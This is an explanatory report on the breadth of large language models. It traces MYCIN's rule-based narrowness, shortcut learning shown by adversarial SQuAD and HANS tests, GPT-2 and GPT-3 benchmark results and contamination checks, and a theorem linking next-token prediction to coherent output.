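# Why large language models can do many kinds of task, and how that breadth has been tested

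## The claim, its terms, and the one-task systems that came before

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, which produces the model's weights, a long list of numbers that determine how the program responds to any input. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. Before about 2020, people usually built or trained a separate system for each language task, such as translating, answering questions about a passage, or sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

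The claim is that one large language model can now do all of these jobs and many more. It can translate, write working programs, answer legal questions and prove theorems, although it was trained mainly to predict text and nobody built a part of it for law or for French. The claim is about *breadth*, the range of task categories that one model with one set of weights performs competently. A *task category* is a family of tasks of the same type, such as arithmetic or reading comprehension. The claim is hard to test because researchers choose which tasks to report, and the test questions may have been in the model's training text, which can include much of the web. Even if the breadth is real, it could come from wide training or from abilities that carry over between tasks, and a test score alone is not enough to tell which.

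### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model reads and predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for each token that could come next. To generate text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The program takes a passage from the training text and computes the model's probabilities for the next token. If the model gave the actual next token probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. A training algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answers are already in the text. *On the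 Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives this as one reason why the method outgrew earlier forms of pretraining, which were limited by the cost of having people annotate examples.

Some text is hard to predict without doing a task. If a document gives an English sentence followed by its French translation, a model that can translate will predict the French better than one that can't. Similarly, a model that can do arithmetic will better predict the last line of a worked sum. Pretraining therefore rewards many abilities, which is a reason to expect a model to acquire some of them, though a weaker one than evidence that it does.

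*Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Around 2018 to 2020, the examples usually came from a single task, so the developer had a separate copy of the weights for each task. *Instruction tuning*, a later variant, trains on many tasks at once and phrases each as a written instruction. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts, a person or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the better-scored attempts more likely. In *in-context learning*, the user puts instructions or a few examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives, and the model does the task without any change to its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 made this method prominent in 2020.

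Researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. The questions should be *held-out*, meaning deliberately kept out of training, because otherwise the score doesn't mean much. Researchers call it *contamination* when test questions or their equivalents get into the training data anyway.

### MYCIN, a system made of rules

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that holds a specialist's knowledge in explicit form. Stanford researchers built it in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for bacterial infections of the blood and, later, for meningitis.

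Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, prints several in English translation. Under one rule, if a laboratory stain shows that an organism of uncertain identity is gram-negative, and the organism is rod-shaped and grows in the presence of oxygen, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, on a scale from −1 to +1, which lets it support a conclusion without proving it. Another rule, with a factor of 1, removes five drugs from the list of candidates whenever the diagnosis is meningitis.

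The program worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules whose conclusions concerned the organism's identity and tested their conditions. If a condition was unknown, it used further rules or prompted the physician for the answer. People wrote all the rules, which numbered 200 in the original system and almost 500 by 1978.

The program did very well within its subject. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, had a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods pick ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. Five infectious-disease faculty members at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that the researchers entered into MYCIN. The treatment each patient had actually received counted as a tenth prescription. Eight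 specialists from other institutions then rated all ten prescriptions for each case without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members, 57.5% for the treatments actually given and 30% for the student. MYCIN's prescriptions always covered every treatable organism, whereas two of the faculty members each failed to do so once. Ten cases is a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and the gap between MYCIN and the best faculty member was two ratings out of eighty. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that MYCIN matched the faculty members than that it outperformed them.

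MYCIN had no knowledge outside its subject. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, used it as his main example in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (1984). He argued that expert systems were "brittle", by which he meant that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limits. McCarthy noted that MYCIN could hold information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not about doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It collected facts about the patient at hand but could not compare two patients, so it could not learn from its cases.

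In McCarthy's best example, a physician tells MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in the intestines, and the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of dehydrating diarrhoea long before, and MYCIN had no rule about that. It would have replied "unrecognized response" if told about the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, which researchers came to understand only after the program was finished. McCarthy still thought MYCIN did reasonably well, so long as the user had the common sense it lacked.

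In this report's terms, MYCIN's breadth was one task category, and its coverage of that category was limited to the rules its developers had written. A rule about gram-negative rods could not help with any other problem.

### Reading systems that passed their tests

By 2017 most work on language no longer used hand-written rules. Researchers instead used labelled examples of a single task to train neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training. These systems had no list of permitted concepts and accepted any sentence as input. Their scores on held-out questions rose quickly, but they could still be brittle, for a quite different reason from MYCIN.

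One popular benchmark was SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, with 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer is always a stretch of words in the paragraph, and the usual score, F1, measures from 0 to 100 how much the model's answer overlaps with the right one. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested the effect of adding one irrelevant sentence to the end of the paragraph.

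They produced these sentences largely with a program that changed key words in the question so that it concerned something else, picked a fake answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Paid online workers then repaired the grammar and discarded any sentence that contradicted the true answer. For a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, the added sentence was "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Another paragraph stated that John Elway was the quarterback who won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. When a sentence was added giving a Jeff Dean the jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a system that had correctly answered Elway answered Jeff Dean instead.

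Across sixteen published systems, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. This test was somewhat harsh, because it tried several sentences on each system and kept the one that did the most damage. With one sentence picked at random, the systems' average was about 47, still a large drop, while people's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. Jia and Liang found that 96.6% of their four main systems' wrong answers under the harsher procedure came from the added sentence. The systems had learned to look for a passage that shared words with the question and contained the right type of answer, and in ordinary SQuAD paragraphs that passage was usually the correct one.

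Jia and Liang then retrained one system on paragraphs with such distractors in them, and its score under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the extra sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start and used a different set of fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the version without the extra training. The retrained system had apparently learned to ignore last sentences and to reject the fake answers used in its training.

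The other test concerns natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). The standard training set, MNLI, has 392,702 sentence pairs. BERT, a Google model pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's test questions. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that BERT reached this score by using a shortcut.

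The premise "The judge called the lawyer" does not imply the hypothesis "The lawyer called the judge", because it leaves open whether the lawyer also called the judge. The right label is therefore "non-entailment". A system that attends to word order can get this right, but a cruder system that answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise will get it wrong. Both systems correctly answer "entailment" for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge".

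Training on MNLI encouraged a network to learn the crude rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,419 training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The label is entailment for 2,158 of them and something else for only 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a second crude rule about the word "not" could handle them. That leaves 128 pairs, in a training set of nearly 393,000, that neither rule gets right.

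To find out, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs generated from thirty templates. The crude rules give the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The set targets word overlap in general and two more specific shortcuts: assuming that the premise implies any unbroken run of its words, or any complete clause within it. BERT was almost always right on the pairs where the shortcuts work. On the other half it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, and on swaps like the judge and the lawyer it scored 0%. People recruited online averaged 76% and linguists 97%. The online group did about equally well on both halves, so difficulty alone does not explain why BERT did so much worse on one of them.

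BERT probably had the information it needed. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same pretrained model did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subject from object. They conclude that the examples in MNLI did not make clear how that distinction affects inference. A model can therefore have an ability in its weights and still not use it in a task that calls for it.

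They also retrained BERT with extra examples in the style of HANS, this time withholding some templates to test what carried over. When the training left out pairs whose hypothesis repeats the premise's opening subordinate clause, BERT scored 100% on pairs like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", from which it does not follow that the senators ran. On withheld pairs of the form "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", from which it does follow that the banker ran, it scored 3%. Training on other templates had moved BERT from one blanket rule to the opposite one on these sentences, so that it labeled almost every repeated clause as not following from the premise.

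Later models do better on HANS, though unevenly. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave several chat models the HANS pairs with an instruction and no examples. The table shows accuracy on the pairs where each shortcut gives the wrong answer. The BERT figures are averages over the templates that McCoy and colleagues report, and the other two columns come from Yuan and colleagues.

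| Shortcut | A pair on which it fails | BERT fine-tuned on MNLI | Llama 2 Chat 13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 16% | 42% | 100% |
| Run of words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 4% | 6% | 73.5% |
| Complete clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 16% | 1% | 80% |

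GPT-4 also scored above 95% on the pairs where the answer is entailment, so it did not get these scores by always answering "non-entailment". Llama 2 was trained on far more text than BERT, but it followed two of the shortcuts almost every time. The fault also persists in systems fine-tuned on MNLI. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports baseline models of this kind that label 94.7% of all HANS pairs as entailment, when the correct share is half.

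A more recent experiment separates flaws in the benchmark from flaws in the model. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all the nouns from MNLI pairs, which leaves many of them impossible for a person to judge. Every system that answers directly, without first writing out its reasoning, kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance score. On ANLI, a similar benchmark written to fool strong models, the same systems kept 14% to 29%. Much of MNLI is evidently solvable from the way its writers phrased the hypotheses. Yet eight current language models correctly answered 93% to 98% of 148 new pairs written without the best-known giveaways, with the nouns in place. The new pairs were fairly easy and most had only one person's label, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, a model that exploits a shortcut on a benchmark can also be able to do without it, and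 the benchmark score doesn't show whether it can.

### "Narrow, then general"

Surveys of the field often describe the move from systems like these to large language models as a change of era. Dhar (2024), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm to distinguish four. In expert systems, people wrote the knowledge down as rules. In machine learning, programs found the rules in data, but people still had to decide which features of the data mattered. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, removed that step and worked from raw images, sound and text. Dhar calls the current paradigm, which is based on pretrained models, "general intelligence". In his example, an older model trained to predict pneumonia from one hospital's records might not work at a nearby hospital, whereas a pretrained model combines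 its information about pneumonia with information about other diseases, places and circumstances. He writes that knowledge can now "transfer seamlessly across applications and to novel situations".

He supports this strong claim mostly with examples, such as a pronoun that earlier versions of ChatGPT misread and later ones resolve. The word "seamlessly" is hard to reconcile with a model that scores 100% on HANS examples testing one shortcut and 73.5% on those testing a closely related one.

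Bommasani and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred researchers at Stanford, instead use the term *foundation model* for a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks. They considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it hides how unfinished such models are and how much they need adapting. They organise their account around *emergence* and *homogenization*. Emergence means that training produces a behaviour nobody explicitly built, and their chief example is in-context learning in GPT-3. Homogenization means that many applications depend on the same few models, so an improvement or defect in one model spreads to all the applications that use it.

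AI researchers aimed for generality from the start, so the history is not simply one of narrow systems followed by general ones. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, which kept its methods for handling goals and subgoals separate from any particular subject. It never became general in practice, because little everyday knowledge fits the form of rules for transforming expressions. Even MYCIN had a general part. As McCarthy describes it, the program compared the condition of a rule with its stored facts and carried out the rule's action when they matched. Nothing in that procedure is specific to medicine, so MYCIN was narrow only in its knowledge.

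The techniques also arrived gradually. Bommasani and colleagues say that neural networks and self-supervised training had existed for decades, and they credit transfer learning and scale with the change. They mention a 2008 system by Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston that trained on something close to BERT's word-guessing task jointly with several practical tasks. By their account, pretraining on text was one specialty within language research until around 2019, when it became something nearly everyone in the field built on.

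BERT complicates this account the most, because it is one of Bommasani and colleagues' leading examples of a foundation model and also the model that scored 0% on the judge and lawyer examples. Its pretrained weights could be used for many tasks, but each fine-tuned copy did only one and learned the shortcuts in that task's data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used these problems with fine-tuning to argue for GPT-3. It noted that fine-tuning typically needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each new task. It also said that the potential to exploit accidental patterns grows as models become more powerful and their training examples narrower, citing the HANS paper among its evidence.

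People also disagreed about whether existing systems were narrow or general. In *From So Simple a Beginning*, Shadbolt (2022) held that AI systems were still "narrow", but he also described GPT-3 as adaptable to a wide range of tasks. There were precedents for his caution. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but its methods proved very hard to apply to anything else. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the company then tried to turn it into a physician but ended up with assistants for routine tasks. Watson had looked broad because it answered questions on many subjects, but that was still one task, and breadth here means the range of tasks a system can do.

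### Training coverage and transfer

Suppose a model gives a good answer, in Portuguese, to a question about tax law. One explanation is *training coverage*, the extent to which its training data already contained tasks of that category. The web has many tax questions with answers, some of them in Portuguese. The other explanation is *transfer*, a change in performance on one task category caused by training on another. Perhaps the model learned tax law from English documents and Portuguese from novels and football reports, and can combine the two. Transfer can also be harmful, as when training on one task category makes a model worse at another.

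Training coverage differs from contamination. A test question is contaminated if it, or something equivalent, was in the training data, so a good score may reflect recall. Coverage means that the question is new but the training data included others of its type. BERT scored 84% on MNLI sentence pairs it had not been trained on, so it had learned something that extends to new cases. But it had been trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs of the same type, and HANS showed how much it depended on that training.

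Historians of computing have used examples to argue for coverage. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a column in Communications of the ACM that compares modern AI with its predecessors, attributes the apparent reasoning of chatbots to a narrow range of classic problems that are common in their training data. The columnist tried the Monty Hall puzzle on the ChatGPT of the time. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning the car. ChatGPT explained this standard version correctly. The columnist then wrote six variants, each changing a word or two so that switching no longer helped, for instance by having the host reveal the car. ChatGPT recommended switching every time. Six prompts to one model, since superseded, cannot support a general conclusion, but they do show a familiar answer overriding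 the question asked, which is what training data that covered the standard version heavily and its variants not at all would produce.

Dhar conjectures that learning to predict text may help a model with many other tasks because prediction was at the right level of difficulty, had plenty of free data, and required the model to learn a great deal about the world. If that is right, what a model learns from one kind of text should transfer to another. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one from its training.

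Coverage and transfer both predict success on a familiar-looking test, so researchers can tell them apart by changing the training. If they remove a category of task from the data and the model can still do it, coverage of that category cannot be the reason. If they add training on one category and another improves, that is transfer by definition. Both may well operate at once, as they seem to have done when researchers tested BERT on the withheld HANS templates. The answer also depends on how broadly one defines a category, since the same result can count as transfer if each sentence pattern is its own category and as coverage if all of inference is one.

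Five questions help to weigh any evidence of breadth.

1. Was the task category held out? SQuAD's test questions were new to the systems that Jia and Liang examined, but the category was the one they had trained on. Scores of that kind say nothing about other tasks.

2. Could the answer have been in the training data? For MYCIN one could read the rules and check. For a model trained on much of the web, outsiders usually cannot, and the developers may find it hard too.

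3. Does the result predict performance on new tasks? BERT's score on MNLI gave no hint of what it would do on HANS, although both tests were about inference between English sentences.

4. Is there a known mechanism? McCoy and colleagues named a specific rule, worked out where it would fail, and found the failures there. A claim of transfer is stronger if someone can likewise point to what the two tasks share inside the model.

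5. Are failures reported? Yu and colleagues listed the three cases in which MYCIN's advice failed to win acceptance from a majority of the specialists, along with the reason: the program had prescribed penicillin alone where many of them wanted two drugs. A list of successes without the tasks that the same model failed could describe a broad system or a narrow one with a good choice of examples.

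## GPT-3: one training objective and dozens of tasks

In 2019 OpenAI trained a model called GPT-2 only to predict web text, without the fine-tuning that had limited each copy of BERT to one task. It then tested the same weights on reading, translation, summarising and trivia, and the scores were mostly poor. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with over a hundred times as many weights, and it did well on enough tasks that its breadth needed explaining.

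### Why predicting text can teach a task

Pretraining lowers the average penalty per token, known as the loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, and x_<t is the sequence of tokens before it. The sum is over all T tokens of the text, and the logarithm is natural.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, lists examples of translation that appeared by chance in the model's training text. One web page quotes the French phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" and translates it as "Patented without government warranty". Suppose a model has read as far as "government". If it can't use the French, it might give "warranty" a probability of 0.05, because many other words, such as "approval" or "funding", are also plausible. The penalty is then 3.0. A model that connects "warranty"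 with "garantie" might give it a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69. On a page of 1,000 tokens, that difference lowers L by only about 0.002, but training covers billions of tokens, and every similar passage pushes the weights in the same direction.

The loss depends on the probability the model gives to the right word, however the model arrives at it. In another example, a man who calls himself "not the cleverest man in the world" quotes a French saying, which the page translates as "I'm not a fool". A model that knows no French might guess "fool" from the man's English description of himself. Training on prediction therefore rewards the ability to translate only where no easier clue is available, much as MNLI rewarded attention to word order in only a handful of its sentence pairs.

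Radford and colleagues treat doing a task as estimating p(output | input, task). Ordinary text can express the task, input and output as one string, such as an instruction to translate into French, followed by an English sentence and its French translation. A purpose-built translation system minimises the same penalties as a language model, but only over the French tokens. A model that predicted every token as well as possible would therefore also predict the translations as well as possible. Real training may stop far short of that ideal. In preliminary experiments, they found that large enough models did learn several tasks this way, though much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

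### GPT-2, the forerunner

OpenAI collected about 8 million documents for training from web pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to and others had voted up. The largest model had 1.5 billion weights. On CoQA, a test made of conversations about a passage, it scored 55 on the F1 scale, compared with about 89 for people. Its score matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 example questions. Some of its success came from crude methods, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.

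The other results were weaker. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions dataset. When the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article to prompt a summary, the result scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the prompt, the score fell by 6.4 points, so the prompt did change which task the model was doing. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), called the scores on such tasks "far from state-of-the-art" but predicted that more data and computing power would raise them.

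Translation was the most informative case, because the researchers had tried to remove all pages in languages other than English from GPT-2's training data. About 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly a five-hundredth of what researchers normally used to train translation systems without paired sentences. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English, while the best system trained without paired sentences scored 33.5. From English into French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word from a dictionary. These results suggest that the remaining French gave GPT-2 a limited ability to translate, although nobody trained a version without French for comparison.

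*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a more direct test. Removing bilingual documents from the pretraining data cut translation scores by 56%, and adding sentences paired with their translations recovered most of the loss. Scores on understanding and reasoning tests in several languages hardly changed. Translation, at least, seems to depend heavily on translated examples in the training data. Understanding and reasoning don't need bilingual documents, perhaps because a model can learn them from each language's own text.

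### The GPT-3 experiment

Brown and colleagues trained eight models based on GPT-2's design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion weights. "GPT-3" usually refers to the largest. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens of filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia, and 93% of the words in the data were English. The researchers did no fine-tuning, so GPT-3 is a cleaner test of what prediction alone can teach than current chat models, which developers also train with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

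They tested every model in three settings, always with fixed weights:

- **Zero-shot:** the prompt contains an instruction in ordinary language and no examples.
- **One-shot:** the prompt adds one worked example.
- **Few-shot:** the prompt contains as many examples as fit, typically 10 to 100, within a limit of 2,048 tokens.

A few-shot translation prompt, for example, contained 64 sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its translation, then a new sentence followed only by an equals sign. The model continued the text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to each option. They took the worked examples from each benchmark's training questions. If a benchmark had a separate development set, they used it to try several numbers of examples and kept the best. A few-shot score therefore depends on somewhat more labelled data than the prompt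 contains.

Brown and colleagues also averaged the results over 42 benchmarks. The zero-shot average rose steadily with model size and the few-shot average rose faster, which suggests that larger models make better use of examples. The researchers warned against treating these averages as a rigorous measure. The averages mix tests on which guessing earns half the marks with tests on which it earns almost none.

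### Results by category

The table gives GPT-3's scores on selected tests, with the best earlier result the paper lists for each. Nearly all the earlier systems had been fine-tuned for the task. CoQA and QuAC scores are F1, translation scores are BLEU, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
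| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| QuAC | Teacher-student dialogue about a passage | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE-h | High-school English exams | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia from memory | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions from memory | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
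| Romanian to English | Translation | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 | 39.9 |
| English to Romanian | Translation | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| Symbol removal | Recover a word with symbols between its letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | none |

The TriviaQA result is the most impressive of these. With a few examples and only its weights to draw on, GPT-3 beat a fine-tuned system that could look up passages in a large text collection. In the two Romanian rows, GPT-3 matched the best systems when translating into English but fell far behind when translating into Romanian, as one would expect from its mostly English training data. The researchers suggest that the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and was designed for English, may have added to the problem.

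On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task in the prompt. A large BERT model scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3 also correctly answered 65.2% of a set of analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, compared with an average of 57% for applicants. When about 80 people tried to tell GPT-3's short news articles from real ones, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

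GPT-3 became less accurate at addition as the numbers got longer. In the few-shot setting, it got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit additions, about 25% of four-digit and about 10% of five-digit. If its error rate per digit had been constant, the three-digit score would imply roughly 69% on five digits. Its method evidently broke down on longer numbers, possibly because long sums are rarer in web text. Accuracy also depended heavily on model size. The next-largest model, with 13 billion weights, solved two-digit sums only about half the time.

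Memorised answers do not explain the arithmetic scores. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. They found 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The model often failed to carry a 1, which looks more like a calculation error than a recall error. But the search covered only the test problems, so it gives little indication of how much other arithmetic was in the training data, and the web contains plenty of other sums.

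### Where GPT-3 failed

GPT-3 did badly when it had to compare two pieces of text. On ANLI, an inference benchmark written to make strong models fail, guessing gives about 33%. All the smaller models stayed near that level, and GPT-3 scored between 34% and 40% in the three rounds, even with examples in the prompt. When GPT-3 had to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, which is chance, and several rewordings of the prompt did not help.

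The researchers suggest the cause is that GPT-3 reads only from left to right, whereas BERT can use the words on both sides of any position. This might also help explain the low scores on RACE and QuAC, where the model may need to reread a long passage. They did not train a two-way model of similar size, so the explanation remains a guess.

How broad GPT-3's abilities appear can depend on which benchmarks are reported. CoQA and QuAC both consist of conversations about a passage, but GPT-3 scored within 6 points of the best system on CoQA and 30 points below the best on QuAC. Reporting only one of these results could have made GPT-3 look as if it had either nearly mastered this kind of task or barely started. Brown and colleagues reported both, and also observed informally that the model had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

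Current models no longer have many of these weaknesses. They add five-digit numbers reliably, and those that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested got nearly all of the new, fairly easy inference pairs right. We can't credit all of the improvement to better prediction, because later models have also had a lot of further training.

### The contamination check

OpenAI tried to remove the test questions from GPT-3's training data. Its program searched for runs of 13 words that a training document shared with a test set, then cut out each match and the text around it. A bug made the program miss overlaps in long documents such as books, and by the time the researchers found it, retraining would have cost too much.

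They instead divided each benchmark into "clean" questions, which shared no such run with the training data (shorter runs counted for some tests), and "dirty" ones. If leaked answers had raised GPT-3's scores, it should have done worse on the clean questions. On most benchmarks the score hardly changed, even though in a quarter of the benchmarks the search marked more than half the questions as dirty.

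Many of those matches were harmless. In QuAC and two other reading tests, over 90% of the questions were dirty, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question or answer. Two benchmarks looked more suspicious. The training data contained 132 of the 273 puzzles in the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, and the score fell by 2.6% on the clean ones. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, it fell by about 3 points. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar fall on PIQA, and since small models memorise less, the dirty questions may just have been easier. Brown and colleagues marked both results with an asterisk. They dropped several other tests because the training data contained nearly all of their text.

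This reporting is unusually frank, but the method has gaps. The clean questions may differ in difficulty from the rest, as the researchers acknowledge, and QuAC had only 38 clean questions out of 7,353. Searching for identical words also misses reworded or translated questions, a weakness that later work on decontamination examines. For tests with few matches and little change in score, such as TriviaQA, the check makes copied questions an unlikely explanation for GPT-3's performance. But the training text could still have stated the same facts in other words, as one would expect for a trivia test.

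### Learning a task or recognising it

Reviewers of Brown and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, disagreed about what it had established. One called it "seminal". Another thought that either such models can reason surprisingly well by "crunching data", or they can't and the field needs better tests. A third saw little scientific contribution because the model differed from GPT-2 mainly in scale, and asked what abilities it had gained for each task.

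Brown and colleagues did not determine whether few-shot examples taught GPT-3 a new task "from scratch" or only helped it identify a task it had learned in pretraining. They thought the answer could also lie between these extremes and expected it to vary by task. They said GPT-3's translation ability must come from pretraining, because 64 sentence pairs are too few to learn Romanian from. They thought GPT-3 was most likely to have learned a new task from the examples when the task involved scrambled or invented words.

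For the scrambling tests, the researchers distorted 10,000 common words in five ways and asked GPT-3 to restore them. Given only an instruction, it rarely succeeded at any of the five tasks. Given examples, it recovered 67.2% of words that had a random symbol between every two letters, and 37.9% of words whose letters had been rotated, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably". The researchers took this improvement as a sign that the model learned the tasks from the prompt, since such artificial puzzles are unlikely to occur in web text, but they could not be certain.

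GPT-3 may instead have already been able to remove symbols, since people do write words with dots or spaces between the letters, and have needed the examples only to recognize the task. A low zero-shot score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the instruction didn't elicit it. The evidence for new learning is stronger for rotated letters, which have less obvious use in ordinary writing. Even there the ability was narrow, because no model could restore a word spelled backwards, and GPT-3 scored under 1% on that test however many examples it had.

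The invented words are weaker evidence, because using a defined word in a sentence is a familiar exercise even when the word is new. GPT-3 used all five invented words plausibly, and the researchers did not select the outputs. For example, after a definition of "to screeg" as swinging a sword at something, it wrote a sentence beginning "We screeghed at each other for several minutes".

The experiment therefore showed that a model can learn in context, but not how training produces that ability, which later researchers studied in much smaller models. It also could not separate coverage from transfer, because nobody had held a task category out of the training data. A good score on any familiar task could have come from examples of that task on the web.

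### What the mathematics of prediction guarantees

Radford and colleagues' argument concerns a perfect predictor, whereas Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a result about models of limited size. They use a *distinguisher*, a yes-or-no test that takes some text and the next k tokens after it and is meant to determine whether those tokens came from the training source or from the model. It might check whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a sum is correct. Its *advantage* is the difference between how often it returns yes for the model's continuations and for the real ones, averaged over starting points in real text.

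The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time and carry a set of internal values from each token to the next. Its parameters are a window of k tokens, a limit ℓ on the distinguisher's size, a limit on its running time, and a tolerance ε. For any choice of these, minimising the next-token loss at two model sizes yields, with probability at least 0.9, a model on which no distinguisher within the limits has an advantage above ε. The required model size grows at most in proportion to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴ and does not depend on the length of the documents.

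The proof turns any detectable fault into a way to reduce the loss:

1. Suppose a distinguisher has advantage α, so that it answers yes more often for the model's text than for real text.

2. Build a new model that handles the text in blocks of k tokens. It multiplies the old probability of each possible block by e^(−α) if the distinguisher answers yes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. This makes the telltale continuations rarer.

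3. The change lowers the loss by at least α²/4k per token. With α = 0.2 and k = 10, that is 0.001. The new network is only modestly larger than the old one.

4. It follows that if a modestly larger network cannot lower the loss by more than ε²/4k, no distinguisher within the limits has an advantage above ε.

5. The loss starts at a finite value and cannot go below zero, so only a limited number of size increases can bring a drop that large. A starting size picked at random from a range ten times as long will avoid them at least nine times in ten.

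Minimising the loss removes the fault even if nobody finds the distinguisher. If the training text consists of correct derivations that a small network can check, a model that meets the theorem's conditions will write mostly correct derivations. The result helps to explain how a system trained one token at a time can produce coherent passages.

The theorem's conditions differ considerably from practice. GPT-3 is a transformer, which is a different kind of network from the one in the theorem. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each size, which real training does not guarantee, and Cao and Vempala leave open how much data this would take. The resulting network may need exponentially many steps to run. Their example is a text that states a large number and then its prime factors. An author can easily write it by choosing the primes first and multiplying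 them, and a reader can easily check it. But a model that generates from left to right has to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for large numbers.

The most important condition for breadth is that the average runs over starting points in the training text. Suppose prompts of a certain kind make up one in 100,000 of those points. A model that fails on all of them gives a distinguisher an advantage of at most 0.00001, far below a tolerance of 0.01. Making the tolerance 1,000 times smaller to catch the failure would make the bound on model size a trillion times larger. If the training source never produces a certain kind of prompt, the theorem doesn't limit what the model does with it at any tolerance.

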